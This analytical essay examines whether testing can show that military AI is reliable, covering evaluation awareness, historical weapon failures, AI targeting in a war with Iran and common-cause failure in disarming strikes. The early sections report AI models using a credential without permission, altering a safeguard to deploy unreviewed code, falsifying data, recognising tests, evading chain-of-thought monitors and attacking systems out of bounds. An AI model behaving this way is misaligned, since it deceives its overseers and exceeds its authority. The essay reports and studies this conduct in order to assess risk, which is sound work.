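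OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete that step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's misbehaviour included using a secret credential without permission and altering a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Astra showed that it was aware of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

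This is good evidence that Astra does not behave better merely because it thinks it is being tested. But the researchers could exclude awareness of being tested only when a model expressed it in words. The same system card reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol can, do more without one, and deliberately underperform without detection when researchers tell it to. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. But in one test, just learning that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could lead Astra to write a much shorter one, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only its chain of thought.

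A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, before acting out of scope, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated. In the Vals AI study, calling the task a game made OpenAI's models mark a school that they had otherwise left alone. A military AI trained entirely in war games might behave recklessly in its first war because it mistook the war for another game.

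### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a system is either sound or unsound, where an unsound system has some aim that would make it fail when needed. Let s be the chance, before the test, that the system is sound, and d the chance that the test exposes the system if it is unsound. Assume a sound system always passes.

There are two ways to get a pass. The system may be sound, with probability s, or it may be unsound and escape detection, with probability (1 − s)(1 − d). The chance that a system that has passed is sound is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

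P(sound given pass) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

| Chance d that the test exposes an unsound system | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.990 |

If unsound systems always recognise the test and behave well during it, the test exposes none of them (d = 0), and a pass should not change the owner's confidence that a system is sound. An owner who is 90% confident before the test and wants to be 99% confident after a pass needs a test that exposes at least 91% of unsound systems.

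More tests help only if the later ones can catch what the earlier ones missed. Suppose s is 0.9 and each test independently exposes 80% of unsound systems. Passing two tests raises the owner's confidence to 99.6%. Now suppose that half of the unsound systems recognise every test and pass it, while each test exposes 80% of the rest. Passing one test raises confidence to 94%, and passing more can never raise it above 95%.

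Passing a test can slightly lower the chance that an AI system is sound. If that chance is 90% before the test, and a sound but clumsy system passes only 90% of the time while an unsound one recognises the test and always passes, a pass lowers the chance to 89%.

Estimating d is the hard part, because an owner seldom has a set of systems it knows to be unsound. Training against a test can also lower d, since the model may learn to pass the test without learning the principle behind it. OpenAI built several of its tests after Astra finished training, so the model could not have trained on them. It developed another in response to the Hugging Face incident, and says it did not create training tasks aimed at that test. OpenAI gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a second copy of the flag where they could get it only by attacking a system outside their task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a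 substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

Yet in AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside systems in 29.2% of runs, more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests ranked the models in opposite orders, although both measured whether an agent under pressure would attack something out of bounds. An owner who had run only the first test would have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI had warned that a zero in the first test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary. That test's d was evidently low for the tendency AISI found.

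Checking the records of a test helps raise d but has a similar limit. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. AISI would have said the same if a model had cheated without the reviewers noticing.

The decisive test for the government in the example is the ultimatum itself, which is hard to imitate. An AI that reads news and intelligence reports could learn from thousands of sources that a real crisis had begun. Its designers could fake those sources in an exercise, but a single inconsistency might reveal that the crisis wasn't real. Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in AISI's simulation.

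### Grounds for more confidence

Developers who have studied their models closely often rate the risk as low. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged the risk from its models' misaligned actions to be "very low, but not completely negligible". OpenAI's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks amount to about one in 1,600, and none involved a wider misaligned plan. These ratings deserve weight because developers see far more of their models' behaviour than outsiders do and have published results that embarrass them.

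However, these ratings are for particular models in particular uses. OpenAI presents its figure as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety elsewhere. If agents made 10,000 decisions in a campaign and the same rate applied, their owner should expect about six serious lapses. The true rate might be much lower with military discipline or much higher with military tasks, and a low rating for office work doesn't establish which.

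Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could be more decisive because it does not depend on the model misbehaving during the test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's internal activity, its training data and its behaviour. The fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed. Three successes in four attempts give an estimate of 0.75 for d, but so small a sample is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.99.

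The teams were also looking for an aim that researchers had planted, like the backdoors detected in other studies. An aim that arises by accident may leave different traces, or may be too vague to recognise as an aim. Anthropic has used similar methods to study evaluation awareness. When its researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. An owner can use this method to estimate how much evaluation awareness makes an AI look better aligned in tests, provided that the researchers have found all the relevant signs.

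AI may also help to fix alignment failures. In August 2026, researchers reported that AI agents carrying out research themselves had mitigated ten such failures. If this work becomes reliable, the leader might not need the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner allows for, because thousands of agents could look for remedies at once. Reliable automated research would also weaken Rendall and colleagues' argument about a race ending in loss of control, since safety research could speed up along with capabilities.

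However, somebody must identify a failure before anyone can mitigate it, and a mitigated failure may still occur occasionally. Help Net Security quotes AISI's view that spotting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question". The ten repairs do not establish whether there are other failures that nobody has looked for.

The owner would also have to trust the automated researchers. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without prompting. In Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions about the falsified data, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human.

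## What war has revealed about untried weapons and AI

The government in the example could look to past wars for better evidence than tests provide. Several weapons that had passed their peacetime trials failed in war. Historians and official inquiries have had decades to work out why, whereas AI's record in war is recent and partly secret.

### A torpedo with three faults

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. For almost two years, many of these torpedoes ran under their targets, exploded too early or hit a ship without exploding. Clay Blair's history of the submarine war, *Silent Victory* (1975), describes three separate faults.

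The torpedo ran about ten feet (three metres) deeper than its crew had set it. Testers had missed this because their practice warheads were lighter than live ones and their depth recorder had the same pressure error as the torpedo's depth control. In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia and measured how deep the holes were. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had been blaming the crews, accepted his finding in August.

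The magnetic exploder was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and go off under the ship's keel. The Navy had tried it with live warheads only twice, in 1926, and one of the shots failed. The Earth's magnetic field also differs between the Pacific and the New England waters where the Navy developed the device. In June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarine crews to switch it off.

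The remaining fault was in the contact exploder. In July 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* fired nine torpedoes squarely into the side of a crippled Japanese tanker, and none exploded. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped others from a crane onto steel plates. A direct hit jammed the firing mechanism about 70% of the time, while a glancing hit often set it off, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. Lighter parts solved the problem, and repaired torpedoes went to sea at the end of September 1943, nearly 22 months after Pearl Harbor.

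The faults in the US Navy's torpedoes took so long to find partly because one masked another. A torpedo that passes under a ship provides no evidence about whether its firing pin works. Engineers who repair the first fault that a war exposes in an AI system may likewise find a second fault that the first had masked. The Navy had time to spend 22 months on repairs because it was fighting a long war, but a government whose ultimatum has just expired would not.

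### Warheads that might have been duds

From 1960, submarines carrying Polaris missiles gave the United States a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack. The designers of the missile's W47 warhead had learned that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion, but a moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 kept them from testing a safer core. Instead, they put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core and added a small motor to pull the wire out when the warhead was armed. The wire became brittle in storage. If it broke or stuck, enough could stay inside to make the warhead a dud.

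The often-cited 75% failure rate for Polaris warheads is an estimate, and sources differ on it. Eric Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), writes that perhaps 75% or more would not have detonated. The historian Chuck Hansen gives 75% for one version of the warhead in 1966, and other accounts give 50% to 75%. All these figures are inferred from the condition of the mechanism, since nobody exploded a large sample of warheads. They apply to a particular period and don't show that three quarters of the force was useless from the beginning.

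The Navy fired one Polaris missile with a live warhead, in May 1962, and the warhead exploded as planned. But a single test would have had a one in four chance of success even if three quarters of the warheads had been duds. The fault also worsened with age, so the 1962 success was weak evidence about the same warheads four years later. According to Schlosser, the designers spent four years trying to repair the mechanism before they gave up and replaced the cores.

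The Soviet Union was probably still deterred, because it had no reason to think the warheads were defective. Weapons with a hidden fault can still deter a rival as long as nobody tests them, but a plan to disarm a rival by force depends on the weapons working.

### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot air-defence system failed in 1991 because of a tiny error in arithmetic. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and its computer converted the count to seconds using a stored value for one tenth that was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error was:

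3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery looked for it in the wrong place.

The General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, said in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that the Army had expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Israeli crews reported on 11 February that the system became less accurate after eight hours. Engineers finished a correction by 16 February, and on 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. If the crew had known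 about the error, they could have cleared it before then by restarting the computer.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado matched the system's criteria for a radar-homing missile. The British inquiry found these criteria too broad and noted that the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, had been trained to trust the system. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it before the Army sent the system to war.

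The task force also praised Patriot for engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If the system had misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a threat, it would have endangered about four aircraft.

Even combat may leave an owner unsure how well a weapon works. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded in 70% of its engagements in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. The General Accounting Office found the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9% of all engagements. For most of the others, nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether Patriot had succeeded.

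### Whether test flights show where missiles would land

Nuclear-armed missiles have never been used in war, and *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examines the resulting dispute over how accurate they would be. The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by flying them from California to the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, where slight differences in gravity could push them off course. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that the Pacific flights did little to show how accurate the missiles would be against the Soviet Union.

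The sceptics worried mainly about bias, the distance between the target and the average point of impact. Suppose half of a missile's warheads land within 200 metres of the target in the Pacific, scattered evenly around it. If unmeasured variations in gravity on the Arctic route moved the whole pattern 200 metres to one side, only about 31% would land within 200 metres of the target. More Pacific flights would measure the scatter more precisely but would not reveal the bias on the Arctic route.

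Guidance engineers replied that they did more than assume one route was like another. They tested the instruments separately, measured gravity from satellites and used the flights to check a mathematical model that could then predict errors on any route. MacKenzie argues that a test alone can't settle the matter, because somebody must judge whether it is similar enough to real use, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. He does not claim that the missiles would have missed.

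MacKenzie also noticed that people's confidence in the missiles' accuracy depended on their position. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew the figures' weaknesses, and outsiders who opposed the programme distrusted them. The most confident people were in between, committed to the missiles but not involved in measuring their accuracy. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough. The advisers who want an ultimatum are in the same position with AI.

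### AI in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in which AI helped plan American strikes on a very large scale. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can then suggest which unit should attack a target and with what weapons. Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and commanders could use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance.

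According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. War on the Rocks gives the same total as the number of strikes, which may differ from the number of targets struck.

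Claude's contribution is less clear. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a modest role in which Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents for Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Before using the campaign as evidence for language models in general, a planner would need to know which of these tasks Claude did and how much of its work users corrected.

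### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the primary school in Minab that Vals AI later used to test image models. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026. The most detailed accounts come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reconstructs the events from those accounts.

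The school stood on land that had been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016, walls separated it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

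Negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, but all started from the same wrong label. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team looked at the school.

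The accounts conflict on several points:

- **Who proposed the target.** EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that, by Bloomberg's account, Maven recommended the site. Albergotti's sources think that the compound was probably on a list that people had built up over decades. Both could be right if Maven recommended a target that was already on the list.
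- **Whether staff relied on AI to catch the error.** Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also gives Palantir's reply, which is that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
- **Whether commanders had a warning.** Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts. KEYT, which carries CNN's reporting, says that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". That is hard to square with the picture of reviewers who had no reason to doubt the label.
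- **Why the building was hit.** A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Most other accounts mention only the outdated label. The US government rejects the mission's findings.

The best-supported explanation is that people failed to correct a record and then approved a strike based on it. No public evidence establishes that AI chose the school independently or that Claude contributed to the error. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part Claude had played when interviewers asked him in June.

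If Bloomberg's officials are right, however, some of Maven's users relied on it for a check it was not designed to make. That would be a failure of verification even if the software worked as Palantir intended. Albergotti makes a reasonable case that more AI could have prevented the strike, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Palantir has since added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but it is not known how many it misses.

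### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI had a clearer part in starting a second error that spring. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that American forces had prepared to act against a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* sets out the steps:

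1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
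5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

The third step may have done the most harm, because the new format made the claim look more reliable without adding any evidence. CHIP, a Polish technology magazine, points out that readers know to be careful with a chatbot's answer but assume that an analyst has checked a standard intelligence report.

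A human check stopped the operation, which counts in favour of keeping people involved. But people had also asked the question, sent out the report and launched the aircraft. The public accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look, so it may have been a routine procedure or somebody may have happened to be suspicious. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that experts told CNN the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce.

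CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about how China would have reacted. Even so, the error involved a major nuclear power and reached the point of launching aircraft.

### What the campaign proves

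The campaign is strong evidence that AI can help an army plan strikes quickly and in great numbers. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI let his forces sift huge amounts of data in seconds and decide faster than the enemy could react. Thousands of strikes in a few weeks support the claim about pace, but it is unclear how much of the increase was due to AI, because the United States also had weeks to prepare and an enormous supply of aircraft and missiles.

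Accuracy is much less certain. No one has published the share of the 13,000 strikes that hit the right target for the right reason. If 1% were based on a mistaken identification, that would be about 130 strikes, and many could have gone unnoticed in places journalists couldn't reach. Klare reports that Maven can also review damage assessments and produce new target lists from them. If those assessments are wrong, the next list will repeat the error.

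In the latest public measurements, from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure how well Maven recognised objects in images, so they are weak evidence of how well Claude ranked targets. War on the Rocks observes that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has since closed, widened or reversed.

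Iran was a less demanding opponent than the rivals in the ultimatum. Many of the targets were fixed installations that American intelligence had studied for years. No public account describes Iran stealing a copy of the AI, planting false data in it or designing decoys to exploit its weaknesses. The campaign therefore doesn't show how such a system would perform against a country able to attack the AI itself. It offers even less evidence about hunting submarines, because they move.

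The record may not apply to the next systems, either. After a dispute about limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised from one to eight the number of companies approved to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks.

### How performance changes when the enemy adapts

Ukraine provides better evidence about an enemy that adapts, since both sides have had years to study each other's weapons. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that the American Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when it first arrived, but only 6% of the time six weeks later because Russia was jamming its satellite navigation. Excalibur does not use AI, but its record shows how quickly a success rate measured in combat can become outdated.

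Jamming also cut the radio links between drones and their pilots. Both sides responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and with software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. The CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy estimates that such software can raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is a success for AI against an active opponent, though in the narrow task of tracking a target that a pilot has usually already chosen.

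Finding the target is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. He thinks autonomy works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, which might describe much of the Iranian campaign. His figure is a rough estimate from a practitioner who sells drones.

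Surprise would help a government planning one overwhelming strike, as it probably did in Iran, because the enemy would have less time to adapt. But a rival that expects an attack can study the Iranian campaign and prepare in peacetime, and if it were given an ultimatum with a deadline, it would know exactly how long it had left.

### The pressure to field AI before testing it

In operational testing, ordinary users try a system under conditions meant to resemble real use. In 1983, Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee such tests independently of the people who develop and buy the weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025 and allowed seven days to carry out the change. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected to save about $300 million a year. War on the Rocks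 reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

Another Pentagon office, for the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The Pentagon has shortened the time available for testing. Its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires it to field the newest models within 30 days of release and sets up a board that can waive testing rules not required by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline. It also called for reliable and controllable AI and for standard methods of testing it, but did not assign an office or any money to this work.

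Critics of rapid AI adoption sometimes underestimate the case for it. Approving software for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time developers may have replaced the model several times. Soldiers who use a tool every day will find faults that testers missed, and a rival that adopts AI faster could gain an advantage. Hegseth's strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

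That judgement is sensible for a model that drafts supply orders, but much harder to defend for a system whose first serious failure could start a nuclear war. Even if testers staged a realistic submarine hunt on each of the 30 days and the AI succeeded every time, its failure rate could be as high as about 10%. War on the Rocks adds that haste could slow adoption, since operators tend to avoid tools whose faults haven't been identified.

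The Pentagon also relies heavily on benchmarks that the AI companies supply, and it has no independent facilities on the scale needed to check them. The June memorandum required it to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their models.

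## How one shared fault can defeat a whole plan

The campaign against Iran could withstand many failures. If a strike missed a depot, planners could send another the next day, and a 95% success rate would have counted as excellent. A government trying to disarm a nuclear rival has almost no room for failure, so the most dangerous fault in its AI is one that affects all the attacks at once.

### What a disarming strike requires

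Political scientists were arguing about such strikes before AI was part of the debate. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, claimed that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning that it could conceivably destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. Their model of an attack on Russia aimed 2,890 warheads at 799 targets, an average of between three and four per target. In the mid-1960s, by contrast, a disarming attack was virtually certain to fail because each superpower had so many weapons and guidance was still so poor (Lieber and Press, 2016).

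Models of this kind usually give each warhead a chance of working and a chance of destroying its target if it works, then multiply the two. A warhead that works 80% of the time, and destroys its target in 95% of those cases, has a 76% chance of success. Planners make up for the 24% chance of failure by sending more warheads, assuming the warheads fail independently.

James Wirtz, one of three critics who replied in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), objected that nobody should assess a first strike as if weapons and strategy would work perfectly. This is a little unfair to the model's treatment of weapons, since Wirtz himself calls its method stochastic, meaning that it leaves individual hits to chance. His objection is stronger against the conditions all the attacks share. The scenario assumes that Russia's submarines are in port, its mobile missiles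 are in their garrisons, and its leaders have too little warning to respond. If one of these assumptions is false, many attacks fail together, however good the warheads are.

An ultimatum would make those assumptions false. Lieber and Press thought that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail, and Wirtz points out that Russia could raise its alert with modest steps such as sending submarines to sea. He also cites an estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads aimed at American cities could kill 25 to 66 million people. Tom Sauer, another critic, thinks that a single accurate, invulnerable weapon is enough to deter an attack. Lieber and Press replied that none of their three critics had disputed their central finding, that the United States could carry out a disarming strike.

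### How far extra attempts can help

Suppose the rival has 300 nuclear targets and each attempt to disable one succeeds with probability 0.76. If the government makes k attempts on each target and all failures are independent, the chance that it disables all 300 is:

(1 − 0.24^k)^300

If there is also a 5% chance of a single fault that makes every attempt fail, such as an error in the AI that chooses where to aim, the chance of complete success falls to 0.95 times the figure above.

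| Attempts per target | Chance of disabling all 300, independent failures | With a 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 37% | 35% |
| 5 | 79% | 75% |
| 6 | 94% | 90% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | just under 95% |

If failures are independent, the government can reach almost any level of confidence by making more attempts. Reaching 94% takes 1,800 attempts, which would require a lot of resources. Wirtz notes that even using the 2,890 warheads in Lieber and Press's scenario would exhaust nearly all of the American strategic arsenal and leave the United States exposed to other nuclear powers. With the shared fault, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 95%.

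The two kinds of failure also leave the rival with very different numbers of weapons. With six attempts per target and independent failures, there is a 6% chance that any of the rival's 300 weapons survive, and in nearly all of those cases only one does. If the shared fault occurs, all 300 survive, and the rival knows it is under attack.

A shared fault doesn't need to be that broad to ruin the plan. A fault that lets only the ten launchers hidden in road tunnels survive reduces the chance of complete success just as much, so the owner has to add up the chances of all such faults, large and small.

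### Countermeasures that work against every attack

The rival would try to make the attacks fail together. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon describes countermeasures available even to a state without advanced AI. If the leader's AI could break into the rival's nuclear command network, the rival could disconnect that network from all others. If AI gave the leader a perfect missile defence, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory beforehand, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. A general could also choose a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, which AI could not predict because it would lack the necessary information.

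Launcher crews could choose their hiding places by the same method, using only a few coins. An AI that had learned to predict their movements would then lose that ability for all of them at once. A plan that covered 300 targets would also miss a smuggled device.

Some of Fearon's countermeasures are riskier than they look. For example, a state caught smuggling a bomb into a rival's capital might start the war it hoped to deter. Fearon also concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons, though he thinks nuclear war might then be one of the lesser worries.

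Fearon's point about evidence is harder to answer. An enormous number of things must go right in a disarming strike, and because it happens only once, planners can't learn from its faults as controllers can when they run a national air traffic system every day. AI might improve the simulations that planners use instead of experience, but Fearon thinks it would be very difficult to tell whether the new forecasts were better or highly misleading.

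The rival may also fire before the government can make its later attempts. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. The calculation above is based on six attempts on each target, but a rival that fires on warning may leave the government time for only one or two.

### Common-cause failure

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that disables many supposedly separate systems. The tsunami of March 2011 left only one emergency diesel generator running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. With a dozen generators, the plant could cope if one failed to start, but the flood reached nearly all of them. The one that kept running was cooled by air instead of seawater, and its electrical panels stayed dry.

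Nuclear engineers have used a simple way to calculate this risk since the 1970s, the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that one unit fails, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from causes shared with the other unit. Two units fail together if the shared cause occurs, with probability βq, or if each fails for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − β)q)². For rare failures, the total is close to:

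βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two units each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, both fail together about 0.11% of the time: 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.008% by coincidence. An engineer who assumed the failures were independent would calculate 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven. Adding a third unit would lower the figure only to 0.10%, because the shared cause would disable all three.

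The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. It also provides no way to estimate β. The nuclear industry can estimate it from decades of records of failed pumps and generators, but no such records exist for AI in a war between nuclear powers.

### Why AI systems share faults

Copies of an AI model are identical, unlike generators from the same factory, which differ a little in workmanship and wear. If one copy misses a launcher under a certain kind of netting, the rest will probably miss it too, and an exploit or a backdoor that works against one will tend to work against all of them. Updates can also spread a fault quickly. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, although they had been working normally before it.

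A government could buy models from several companies, but those companies train them on much of the same internet text and by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same answer on 99.87% of those.

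The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Better models can still be more reliable, but as models improve, an owner should expect less from using a second one as a check. Suppose two old models each fail 10% of the time with a β of 0.1, and two new models each fail 1% of the time with a β of 0.5. By the beta-factor formula, joint failures fall from about 1.8% for the old pair to 0.5% for the new pair. Adding the second model cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than five for the old pair, but only by about half for the new one.

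A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Correlated errors may not be the only reason the vote did poorly, since weaker models may also have outvoted the best one. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that is little help to a commander who doesn't know which model to believe.

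Some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran models five times on difficult science questions, paired their answers, and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. This share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models. An owner who compared the two answers would therefore see a disagreement in 97.9% of these cases with the most independent pair, but in only 53.5% with the least independent.

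All three studies used questions with set answers, so none of them gives the β for a search for missile launchers. That β could be higher, because two models can get a science question wrong in different ways, but two detectors that both miss a launcher always make the same error of reporting that nothing is there.

The same problem limits AI that checks other AI. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents can do worse than one ideal decision-maker with the same information, unless new information enters the chain. A second agent that re-examines the first agent's satellite image may catch a reasoning error, but it can't correct an outdated image. They also cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation completed more tasks but broke more rules about what the agents were authorised to do.

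### What diversity can buy

Suppose the government buys a second AI system from another company. It too has a 5% chance of a fault that disables all its attempts, and the two faults are independent. If each system handles half of the targets, both must work for the plan to succeed, and the highest possible chance of complete success falls from 95% to 90%. If both systems attack every target, the plan can still succeed when one system fails, and the limit rises to 99.75%.

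Getting close to that limit takes many more attempts. With three attempts per target from each system, the chance of complete success is only 85%, lower than the 90% from six attempts per target by one system, because if one system is faulty, the other's three attempts are too few. With six per target from each, the chance is 99%, but the government needs 3,600 attempts instead of 1,800. If the two systems share half of their disabling faults, the same 3,600 attempts give about 97%.

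Nuclear planners have long used a version of this called cross-targeting, aiming different types of weapons at the same important target. It is harder with AI, because the government's lead may rest on one company's newest model, and a second model of equal quality may not exist. Training two models on separate data makes their errors less alike, but photographs of a rival's launchers are scarce, and dividing them could make both models worse. Giving one system cameras and the other radar would probably help more, since a net that hides a launcher from cameras may not hide it from radar. Both systems would still depend on the same list of places to search.

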